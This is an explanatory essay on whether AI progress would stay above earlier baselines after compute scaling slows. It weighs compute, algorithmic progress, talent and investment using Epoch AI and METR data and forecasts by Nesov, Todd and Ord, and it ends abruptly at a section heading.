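# Whether AI progress continues after scaling limits: investment, talent and tools

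## What is meant by a scaling limit and by the earlier baseline

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, developers run text, images or practice problems through it, compare its output with the output they want, and adjust the parameters slightly, repeating this a great many times. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

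Scaling means improving models by using more compute, more data and more parameters. The compute used for leading models has grown several-fold a year since about 2010, partly because chips have improved and partly because companies have bought more of them. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, since a quantity that quadruples every year grows about a millionfold in ten years. A scaling limit is the point at which compute can no longer grow at its recent rate, or at which the returns from adding more no longer cover the cost. Compute may keep growing after that point.

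### The parts of growth

When researchers find a better training method, they can reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a new method needs a third of what the old one needed. A company that adopts it gets from its existing chips what would once have taken three times as many. The usual bookkeeping, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, explains in its newsletter, is to multiply the compute by this gain and to call the product effective compute:

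effective compute = training compute × algorithmic progress

training compute = spending × price-performance

Price-performance is how much compute a dollar buys. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that lets the same compute produce a more capable model, including better training data as well as better algorithms.

Because the parts multiply, their growth rates add once they are in logarithms, and the easiest logarithm to think in is the number of doublings per year. Take some invented figures: spending doubles once a year, price-performance improves by half a doubling, and better methods add one and a half. Effective compute then doubles three times a year, which is 8x. If spending stops growing and nothing else changes, two doublings remain, or 4x. (Real estimates of the algorithmic term are very loose, with 2x to 50x a year as the range in the Epoch AI newsletter.)

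Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, carry the same sum one step further, from compute to what models can do:

growth of capability = responsiveness × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic progress)

Responsiveness here is the percentage by which capability rises when compute rises by one percent and the methods stay the same. A limit on compute removes one term of the sum and leaves the other if the two are independent. They may not be, because researchers use compute to test their ideas. If that experimental compute also stops growing, the algorithmic term may fall too. Much of the disagreement about what follows a scaling limit is about whether this would happen.

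### Physical limits, financial limits and diminishing returns

A physical limit is a shortage that money cannot fix in the time available: too little electric power where companies want data centers, too few advanced chips, or too little fresh training data. Power plants and chip factories take years to build, so the lead time (the time between deciding to build computing capacity and using it) matters as much as the budget. A data shortage is different because a company can still buy chips, but it gets less improvement from them.

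A financial limit sets in when more capacity could be built but nobody will pay for it, because revenue or investors' patience has not kept up with the cost. Such a limit can slow growth without stopping it. Whitfill and colleagues base their main scenario on OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute. In that scenario, compute grows at about its historical pace until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

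Diminishing returns are harder to spot because ordinary scaling already involves a mild form of them. If a tenfold increase in compute produces one step in capability, the next step takes ten times as much again, and companies have accepted this for years. The limit comes when the next step is worth less than it costs, or when a tenfold increase starts to produce a smaller step than it used to. Whitfill and colleagues offer some evidence on whether the steps are shrinking from two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose larger versions use the same methods as the smaller ones but more compute. Over about four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute raised the length of task a model could manage by a fairly steady proportion, with some leveling off at the top. The fit improved when they accounted for Meta's use of the same text to train every size of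 Llama, which gave the largest version too little data for its size. They do not consider this evidence decisive, and both families date from 2024.

It matters which limit comes first. If chips or power run short while customers keep paying, AI companies still have money for researchers and software. If money runs short, both salaries and chip purchases are at risk. If returns to scaling fall, companies may have a lot of compute they can redirect to experiments.

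An early warning of a scaling limit shows how much such forecasts depend on the growth rate they assume. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes a report from the same year by Lohn and Musser, who projected training costs forward and concluded that cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties made the pace of compute growth unsustainable. They thought a slowdown might already have begun. But they had assumed that compute doubles every 3.4 months, or more than 11x a year, and Sevilla and colleagues found much slower growth in a larger set of models. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute for training and experiments kept growing at a roughly constant exponential rate through 2025.

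### Three earlier baselines

The earlier baseline is the pace of AI progress before a given surge. AI has had more than one surge, so the phrase can mean the pace before about 2010, during the 2010s, or just before the speed-up of 2024. The best long record for the two older periods is of training compute, which is an input. Good measures of what models can do exist only for the years around 2024, so the baselines are not all in the same units.

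Sevilla and colleagues estimated the compute used to train 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, with an uncertainty range of 17 to 29 months. This is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It suggests that training compute grew in those decades mostly because chips improved, and that researchers did not greatly increase their budgets.

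After 2010, as deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) took over the field, compute growth rose from 0.6 doublings a year to about 2, or one doubling every 6 months. If price-performance kept improving at its older pace, about 1.4 of those 2 doublings came from bigger budgets and longer training runs. By this rough estimate, a purely financial limit that froze budgets and run lengths would return compute growth, though not necessarily AI progress, to its pre-2010 pace of 0.6 doublings a year.

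The 6-month doubling time is an uncertain baseline for the 2010s. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, a few corporations trained models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models at the time, and the compute of these largest models doubled only about every 10 months. Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that the large models form a separate trend. Earlier estimates also differ widely. Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, while Lyzhov found one of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Lyzhov pointed out that GPT-3, the model trained with the most compute in 2020, used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, the record holder of 2017. Someone who looked only at record holders in 2020 could have concluded that scaling had already reached its limit.

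One of the two main yardsticks for the 2024 speed-up is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Using data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which split the data at April 2024 instead, also found that the pace roughly doubled, from about 8 points a year to 15.

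The index has continued to follow the faster trend. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Epoch's trend for early September 2026 was about 165. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models had the highest scores on the index by November. The trend for mid-November was 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. A one-point difference means little, because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, scored 161 in one edition and 162 in another.

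The other measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success against the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though it is often misread to mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

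*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The seven-month figure includes the start of the faster period, so the pace before 2024 was, if anything, slower. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March, METR corrected a fitting error, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is about a third of one doubling, too little to close the gap between 89 days and seven months.

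A doubling time of *d* months converts to a yearly factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*:

| Period | What doubled | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 2010 | Training compute | about 20 months | 1.5x |
| 2010 to 2022 | Training compute, most systems | about 6 months | 4x |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Training compute, largest systems | about 10 months | 2.3x |
| 2019 to early 2025 | METR 50% time horizon | about 7 months | 3.3x |
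| Since 2024 | METR 50% time horizon | 89 days | 17x |

The table excludes the ECI because it is a scale of points without a natural zero. One can compare ECI rates with each other but, without that zero, cannot convert them into yearly factors.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the 2024 break in four measures by fitting various curves to the earlier part of each record and checking how well they predicted the later part. The ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth index, based on unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve in five attempts and without outside tools, showed none. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by trial and error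 because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

Equal ratios on METR's time-horizon scale don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, and models passing through the easy stretch will seem to speed up even if they are improving no faster than before. METR is also running out of tasks at the upper end of the scale. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. The full title of its November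 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also mentions the growing difficulty of measurement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the horizon on real research work grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. The speed-up on benchmarks looks well established because several independent measures show it, but its size outside benchmarks is much less certain.

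By several measures, models began to improve faster on benchmarks in 2024, but nobody has yet shown how much of that carries over to ordinary work.

It is also not clear that faster compute growth caused the break. Epoch AI lists several changes that came within a few months of each other: companies let models use more compute while answering, relied more on trial-and-error training, and had models write out their reasoning. Companies may be able to make some of these gains only once. More recently, METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR is sure faster compute growth is not the reason. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the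 evidence that METR found most useful. METR also grants that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

### Level and rate

The claim that progress stays above the baseline is about the rate of growth, not the level of capability, which can keep rising under almost any of these scenarios. Extending the ECI trend of the older, non-reasoning models to September 2026 gives about 145, some 20 points below GPT-6 Astra. If progress fell back tomorrow to the baseline rate of 6 points a year, capability would stay some 20 points above the old trend.

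The difference is starker for time horizons because they grow exponentially. A 16-hour horizon growing at the older rate of 3.3x a year would reach about 53 hours after a year. That 37-hour gain would be larger than all previous years' gains combined, so people might not notice that growth had slowed to the baseline rate.

Rates are also easier to measure than levels, at least here. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A high level also does not show what a model can usefully do. Hong tested six models on real work tasks at Epoch AI, and none, not even the two that ranked highest on the ECI,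 met the standard for an employee.

There are four main positions on what happens to the rate of AI progress after a scaling limit. People who expect a slowdown think that progress slows roughly in proportion to compute growth; in Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving compute growth halves progress. Those who expect a floor agree that progress slows, but think it stays above an earlier baseline because the commercial value of AI, the researchers it has drawn in and the tools they have built will outlast the surge in compute. Others expect no slowdown because they think better methods, perhaps found by AI systems, will make up for the missing compute. Those who are pessimistic about investment expect a collapse, in which funders withdraw and progress drops below the baseline for a time. The strength of the floor claim depends on which baseline is used. Talent and tools could beat the pace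 before 2010 fairly easily, but beating the pace just before 2024 would be much harder, because compute was then growing several-fold a year and they would have to replace most of what that growth contributed.

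## The case that progress slows when compute growth slows

In 2022 a first-year PhD student writing as phdead posted *We have achieved Noob Gains in AI* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in the future of AI. "Noob gains" is weightlifters' slang for the quick strength that beginners build in their first months of training and can't repeat. phdead thought that AI had just had its noob gains, and that anyone who extrapolated from them would be disappointed.

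The post traced the gains to changes that could happen only once. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, used a design about 25 years old. The design had become practical because video-game chips were now cheap and almost a thousand times faster. Nvidia then adapted those chips to neural networks, and free software such as PyTorch let people train models without understanding the hardware. Researchers added the transformer, a network design that runs very efficiently on such chips, and found ways to split one large model across many chips and to train models on raw text by having them guess hidden words. All of this dated from 2018 or earlier. In phdead's view, the main effect of these ideas was to let companies use more chips on one problem.

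By 2022 the largest training runs cost about $10 million. Models could not grow a thousandfold again, phdead wrote, because nobody was yet willing to spend billions on a run, and progress would probably slow in the most studied areas of AI. One reader put it more bluntly, in a summary phdead called "spot on". The reader said that companies had used up a compute overhang (computing capacity that nobody had yet applied to AI) and that Google's language model PaLM was about as large as models would get for the foreseeable future. In reply to another reader, phdead predicted "a chilly fall" in which expectations would become more realistic, but not a full winter like those when AI funding had dried up. Others replied that the money and talent already in the field would soften the slowdown.

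### What became of the 2022 forecast

phdead's forecast about spending was wrong. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars, five companies have been able to spend that much, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Training runs soon became far larger than PaLM's. Progress in the most studied areas did not slow either. It sped up in 2024, partly because of reasoning models, which phdead had not foreseen.

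A weaker form of the underlying argument still holds. The industry could use up its overhang only once, as phdead argued, though phdead misjudged how much was left. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* makes much the same argument four years later. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, their factories could switch quickly to new designs, and vast amounts of text were available in digital form. Some of these advantages will eventually run out, but nobody can use this kind of argument to predict when without estimating how much remains. Phdead's guess was off by a factor of hundreds for money alone.

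Another weakness, which a reader pointed out at the time, is that if so few new ideas had produced so much progress, one more good idea might be enough for several more years. Reasoning training looks like such an idea.

### How long it would take to repeat this decade's scaling

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) estimates when progress would slow, based on how fast the computing systems used to train leading models are growing and how much of that growth comes from increased spending.

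| Year | Training system | Computing speed relative to 2022 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 1x | |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | 14x | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips, for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas | about 160x | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend holds | | about 2,000x | $140 billion |
| 2050, if spending stays at the 2028 level | | about 4,000,000x | $140 billion |

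From 2022 to 2026, the computing speed of training systems grows by about 3.55x a year. Price-performance improves by only about 1.4x a year, so most of the growth comes from larger budgets. If costs keep rising as they did between 2024 and 2026, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov calls the 2028 cost borderline plausible, but doubts anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI is far more capable by then.

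Once spending stops rising, compute grows only 1.4x a year. It then doubles about every two years instead of every six or seven months, slightly slower than before 2010. Compute would have grown 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years.

Nesov also expects that second increase to improve models less, because companies will have no more natural text to train on. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which saves compute but requires several times as much text. For a model that uses one parameter in 32 at a time, he estimates that a 2026 training run would ideally take 400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a 2028 run about 1,400 trillion. Two datasets that companies described in 2025 held 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Repeating a text up to five times is nearly as good as having new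 text, but a company with even 100 trillion tokens would have to repeat them 14 times for the 2028 run, which he thinks would probably not work well.

Reasoning training could make up for the shortage, but in 2025 Nesov was unsure whether it teaches models anything new. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave models many attempts at each problem. The reasoning-trained models beat the original models they were built from when both had few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that the training mostly makes models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. If so, the original model's abilities limit what further reasoning training can achieve. Nesov expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

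Readers of the post challenged the 1.4x figure as either too low or too high. One estimated growth from the supply of chips instead, with production rising 1.3x a year and hardware improving 1.2x, and got about 1.56x. Nesov agreed that the largest AI companies would be richer by 2050 and could spend more, and moved his date to about 2045. Another reader thought 1.4x might be too high because chip designers pay for research out of their sales, so flat spending on chips would also slow their improvement. Nesov replied that he was using the historical trend as an anchor and did not claim to know it would hold.

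A third reader, who agreed with him about compute, expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. This reader reasoned that companies take time to learn how to use very large systems and would get more out of the chips and staff they already had.

Nesov cannot confidently rule out this projection, but he does not particularly expect it to come true. It assumes that reasoning training fails to work at scale and that nothing else transforms the field before 2045.

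### Researchers as a second limit

Nesov's projection covers compute but not algorithmic progress. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that algorithmic progress would slow at about the same time.

On compute he reached a similar conclusion by a different route. He expected companies to be paying about $10 billion for a single training run by 2028. Another tenfold increase would take investment of hundreds of billions, more than the yearly profits of the largest technology companies at the time, and the one after that would take trillions. AI chips would already use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, but fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. Todd concluded that compute growth would most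 likely slow between 2028 and 2032. (Epoch AI has argued that lengthening lead times will slow it too.)

Todd argued that each discovery makes the next one harder, so the field needs an exponentially growing number of researchers to keep up a constant pace. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers roughly doubled every two years. He thought that if the research workforce must double every one to three years, its growth would probably start to slow in the early 2030s for lack of talent. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, so slower compute growth would hold them back further.

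Todd gave the example of an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which takes about 2.5 years when compute and algorithms each improve 3x a year. He wrote that it would take more than 14 years if they improved by only 50% a year. That figure is roughly right if 50% is the combined rate. If each improves by 50%, effective compute grows 2.25x a year and the advance takes about 7 years, still nearly three times as long as the original 2.5.

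Todd did not think a slowdown was certain. He gave roughly even odds that AI would have transformative effects by around 2030, before the limits took hold, because by then it could earn enough to pay for further growth or do part of the research itself. He said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

### Poor returns from scaling

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, is less concerned with how long compute can grow than with what companies get for it. His first argument is about scaling laws, the measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and its error in predicting text. In measurements that OpenAI published in 2020, the relationship is roughly

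error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

If error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a company must multiply its compute by 2^20, or about a million, to halve the error. Ord told 80,000 Hours that companies have done this once and would need a million times more compute to do it again. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given error by about a factor of three each year, but it does not change the exponent, so the next halving will still take a million times more compute than the last.

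These figures show that scaling soon becomes unaffordable, but not that its benefits are small, because prediction error is a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it, and people found each clearly better. Ord himself points out that a model's financial value may grow much faster than its technical scores.

His second argument is about reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. He compared two charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, showing its accuracy on problems from a high school mathematics competition. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000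 times more compute to match the gain from thinking 100 times longer. OpenAI's data for the next model, o3, fit this estimate, as accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Ord then asked what it would take to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next, when each generation used about 100 times the training compute of the last. By two earlier estimates, thinking time would have to grow about 1,000-fold. Reinforcement learning compute would have to grow about a millionfold, because it needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking time does.

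Because companies started from almost nothing, the first millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute at most doubled the total cost of training, by Ord's estimate. In July 2025, however, a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. From that point, ten times more reinforcement learning makes training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive. Another millionfold increase would take about five years of the world's electricity production.

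80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to longer thinking time. Companies pay for that thinking every time someone uses the model, so they would need many more chips to extend it as quickly again. Ord has also suggested that the cost of the longest tasks AI agents can do may be rising faster than the length of those tasks.

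Critics have found several weak points. Ord had to read his slopes off charts from which the companies had removed the numbers. The cost estimates for agents come from stopping them partway through their work. In an exchange in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that an agent set up to work within a small budget would probably do better, and Ord accepted the point.

Others dispute his view that progress from pretraining is slowing. Part of the evidence for that view was the lukewarm reception of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. But GPT-4.5 used only about 10 to 15 times the compute of GPT-4, so one should expect a smaller improvement than between earlier generations. According to a comment in the online discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, progress also paused because most of the available chips could not run much larger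 models efficiently. The next step would probably come in late 2026 or early 2027, with better hardware.

Ord replies that prediction error can keep falling after the practical benefits have faded. If developers trained a model on Wikipedia and an unending supply of nursery rhymes, its predictions would keep improving, but it would not become more capable in the real world. He thinks the same may happen when a model that has already learned from most books is trained on more internet comments.

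### Ord's forecast and the models of 2026

Ord gave his latest forecast in a February 2026 discussion with readers (Tremlett and Ord, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, 2026). He compared scaling to a tailwind behind AI progress and expected it to lose about half its strength. He predicted only a bit of slowing in 2026, since companies could still increase reinforcement learning perhaps tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He also allowed that new kinds of scaling might keep arriving as old ones ran out, as happened with Moore's law.

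Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had not slowed by November 2026. The most striking results were in mathematics. *AI #189*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, reports that in early October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of "Pro-level" compute per problem. By late November, according to *AI #196*, Levent Alpoge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had also published a record of how much its models had improved at predicting text in pretraining.

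This evidence counts against the more pessimistic claims of 2025. The record suggests that pretraining has kept improving, although the gains may come from better data and algorithms as well as more compute. The proofs make it hard to believe that, at least in mathematics, reasoning training only brings out what a model could already do.

The results are still compatible with Ord's forecast because he put the slowdown after 2026. He had also warned that benchmarks overstate progress in areas where answers are hard to check or where companies don't care enough to train heavily. Writing is one such area, and *AI #196* calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at it. Hong's results on real work tasks also fit this pattern.

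The next year or two should be a better test, because informed people now make opposite predictions. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, predicts much faster gains within that time, as AI begins to automate AI research as it has already begun to automate mathematics. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots.

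### The shared premise

A limit on compute does not by itself produce a large slowdown. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* calculates what would happen if investment in AI stopped rising as a share of the economy. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year and hardware improvement of 1.4x a year would together increase effective compute by 4.2x a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. With Nesov's current figure of 3.55x a year for compute and the same 3x for algorithms, a tenfold increase takes just under a year. Progress would therefore slow by about 40%, far less than the 2050 date suggests.

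A larger slowdown requires algorithmic progress to slow as well. If it slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, it would drop from 3x to about 1.3x a year, and a tenfold increase in effective compute would take 3.7 years. The case for a sharp slowdown therefore assumes that the other inputs grow because compute and money grow. More money pays for more researchers, more compute lets them run more experiments, and many of their best ideas are ways of using more compute.

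The four writers rely on this premise to different degrees. phdead relied on it heavily, arguing that the period's main research advances mattered because they let companies use more chips. Todd states it outright for experiments. Nesov assumes that no transformative new method will arrive. Ord relies on it least because he expects researchers to matter more once scaling matters less, which helps explain why he forecasts a weaker boost to progress and not a standstill.

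People who expect faster progress also see a compute slowdown as a risk to their forecasts. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. One reason he gives that it could take longer is a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028. The bottleneck would slow progress more than he expects if algorithmic progress has depended on compute more than he thought.

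## The case that commercial value, talent and tools keep progress above the baseline

A commenter replying to phdead's 2022 post expected AI progress to stay above "the previous baseline" even if the field hit scaling limits. The commenter, who said they were "definitely not an expert on AI", accepted that the field might hit such limits and that progress might then "regress somewhat". But they thought much of what had sped up progress would remain. AI systems had become commercially valuable, many talented people had entered the field, and good tools were plentiful.

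The reply gives all this in two sentences and leaves several steps out. In full, the argument is roughly this:

1. Commercial value, talent and tools each make AI progress faster than it would otherwise be.
2. All three are greater now than they were in the baseline period.
3. They will remain after compute stops growing at its recent rate.
4. What they add, compared with the baseline period, outweighs any loss from slower compute growth and harder research problems.
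5. Progress will therefore be faster than in the baseline period, even if it is slower than at its peak.

The commenter asserted that the three factors would remain but gave no reason to think they would be enough, which is harder to show. The commenter probably used "the previous baseline" to mean the pace of the 2010s, but someone who repeats the argument today may mean the pace just before 2024.

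Nobody can test the claim directly yet, because the scaling limit has not arrived. Training compute has continued to rise, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*.

### How each factor would speed up progress

Commercial value brings in money for chips, salaries and experiments. Another reader of phdead's post described a possible loop in which more useful models earn more and attract investment, which pays for better models. In 2022 this reader thought training budgets were unlikely to grow much further, but added that human labor is so expensive that an artificial replacement could be profitable even if it cost a great deal to train. Customers can also supply training data. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, mention a service that lets OpenAI's customers adapt its models to their own problems. People in the field thought OpenAI was using the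 service to collect data from many domains for a future model.

Talent helps because nobody knows in advance which idea will work, and more people can try more ideas at once. The commenter thought this had already happened at DeepMind and OpenAI, which seemed to have gone from one big release a year to several by running projects in parallel. Someone else replied that both companies had already had several groups working for some time and that little had changed. OpenAI's staff has grown about tenfold since 2022.

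Better tools make ideas easier to try. By 2022 a programmer could run a leading model for many purposes with a single line of code. phdead acknowledged this but thought a lack of good software was holding back very little research. If so, better tools mostly help people who apply AI, and do less for those trying to advance it. One reader accepted the point but thought AI programming assistants could still speed up software development.

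The commenter also argued that some ideas only work once computers are powerful enough. Programmers used to specify by hand which visual features an image-recognition system should look for. Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet, learn the features themselves, but this became practical only when computers could handle learning both the features and how to combine them. A newer example the commenter gave was Gato, a DeepMind model that learned many different tasks by imitating specialized systems. A smaller network would probably have forgotten the old tasks as it learned new ones. The commenter expected many other such ideas to be feasible already or soon. These ideas need a lot of compute, but not continued growth in compute, so researchers could keep finding them for some time after a scaling limit.

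### Whether the next method would arrive in time

Other readers gave reasons to expect a new method before progress slowed much. A machine-learning engineer pointed out that far more money was now going to basic research, some of it possibly to "the next big thing". The engineer's only worry was that academics might continue in the wrong direction out of habit. The engineer also saw video as an obvious next source of training data, but conceded that if hardware stalled, there might not be enough compute or money for a model that large.

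Another comment described an overhang of unexplored theory and technique, because making transformers bigger had worked so well that researchers had little need to try anything else. One reader expected AI to follow a series of S-curves, in which each technique improves quickly and levels off, and a newer one takes over. Graphics chips took over in this way when ordinary processors stopped getting much faster. The reader thought the methods of the late 2020s were probably already in development in 2022, and that large companies would only have to adopt them when the old ones stopped improving. The same reader doubted that a field barely ten years into its boom had made most of its easy discoveries.

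The reader who suggested that one more good idea might bring several more years of progress also said that, if phdead was right, fundamental advances are rare. That would make further impressive results less likely, even though fewer advances are needed.

These are good reasons to expect another advance, but they give little indication of when it will come. Progress can stay above a minimum rate only if advances come fairly regularly. The transformer dates from 2017 and the first reasoning models from 2024, and for much of the time between them, companies improved their models by making them larger. After a scaling limit, progress could be slow during a similar gap unless smaller improvements sustained it.

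### The apparent stall of 2024

In late 2024, three news organizations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and probably the best-known advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". In November 2025 he called this an "age of research", like the 2010s but with much bigger computers.

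Narayanan and colleagues advised against reading much into such statements. They argued that Sutskever had a reason to promote scaling when he was at OpenAI, because the company needed to raise money. By late 2024 he ran a startup, Safe Superintelligence, with far less capital than its rivals, and had to persuade investors that it could compete. They also thought it too early to declare model scaling dead. Companies might be holding back larger models because of technical trouble with training across several data centers. Outsiders also didn't know whether any company had tried training on YouTube videos rather than transcripts.

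They expected rapid short-term gains from inference scaling, which lets a model use more compute while it answers. They thought the gains would be uneven and depend more on better algorithms than on investment in hardware. In one of their experiments, a model wrote solutions to coding problems until an automatic checker accepted one. If the checker made even occasional mistakes, performance often peaked after about ten attempts and then got worse.

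They also saw advantages in an end to model scaling. Many researchers outside the big companies had felt they could do little but wait for the next large model. Now ideas the field had dropped, such as older planning methods, were worth trying again, and startups and universities could compete on more equal terms. This supports the talent factor better than the size of the workforce does, because it suggests that scaling had left some of that workforce idle.

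What followed is the closest thing so far to a test of the floor claim. When one kind of scaling seemed to falter, researchers turned to another approach, and progress on benchmarks sped up. But the new approach also used a great deal of compute, and total compute kept growing several-fold a year. The episode is therefore good evidence that researchers can find new uses for growing compute, but much weaker evidence that they could sustain progress without that growth.

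### A slow scenario to 2035

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), Steve Newman, who writes a newsletter about AI, described the slowest course of progress he could make a good argument for, excluding catastrophes and deliberate pauses. He called it a lower bound. In this scenario, gains from simply scaling data and model size fade. Reasoning models keep improving, but mainly on self-contained tasks with clear answers. Further progress requires breakthroughs as important as transformers or reasoning models, and these come only once every few years.

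In Newman's scenario, AI companies use their own tools as much as they can, but this only doubles the speed of the people looking for breakthroughs. He bases this on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how fast the whole can go. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and none of the other half, the researcher would be only twice as fast. Training also becomes more complicated, so progress gets harder even as research budgets rise. Investors may pull back for a time, ending the exponential growth of budgets without causing a full AI winter. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and can do things that seemed almost unimaginable in 2020, but it has not drastically changed the world.

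In Newman's scenario, commercial value, talent and tools all continue to support progress, though each is weaker than optimists hope. One breakthrough every few years would be at least as fast as the pace from 2017 to 2024. However, budgets keep rising for at least part of the period, so the scenario doesn't cover budgets that stay flat from the start.

AI progress and investment have so far exceeded the scenario. Newman expected tasks that take people more than a few hours to be especially difficult. METR has since measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, although on well-defined tasks, where he did expect gains. He also listed geometric growth in data-center spending as a sign of faster progress. Capital expenditure by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that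 explain the state of AI* (2026). The pullback in investment that would test his lower bound has not happened.

### The AI100 panel's forecast

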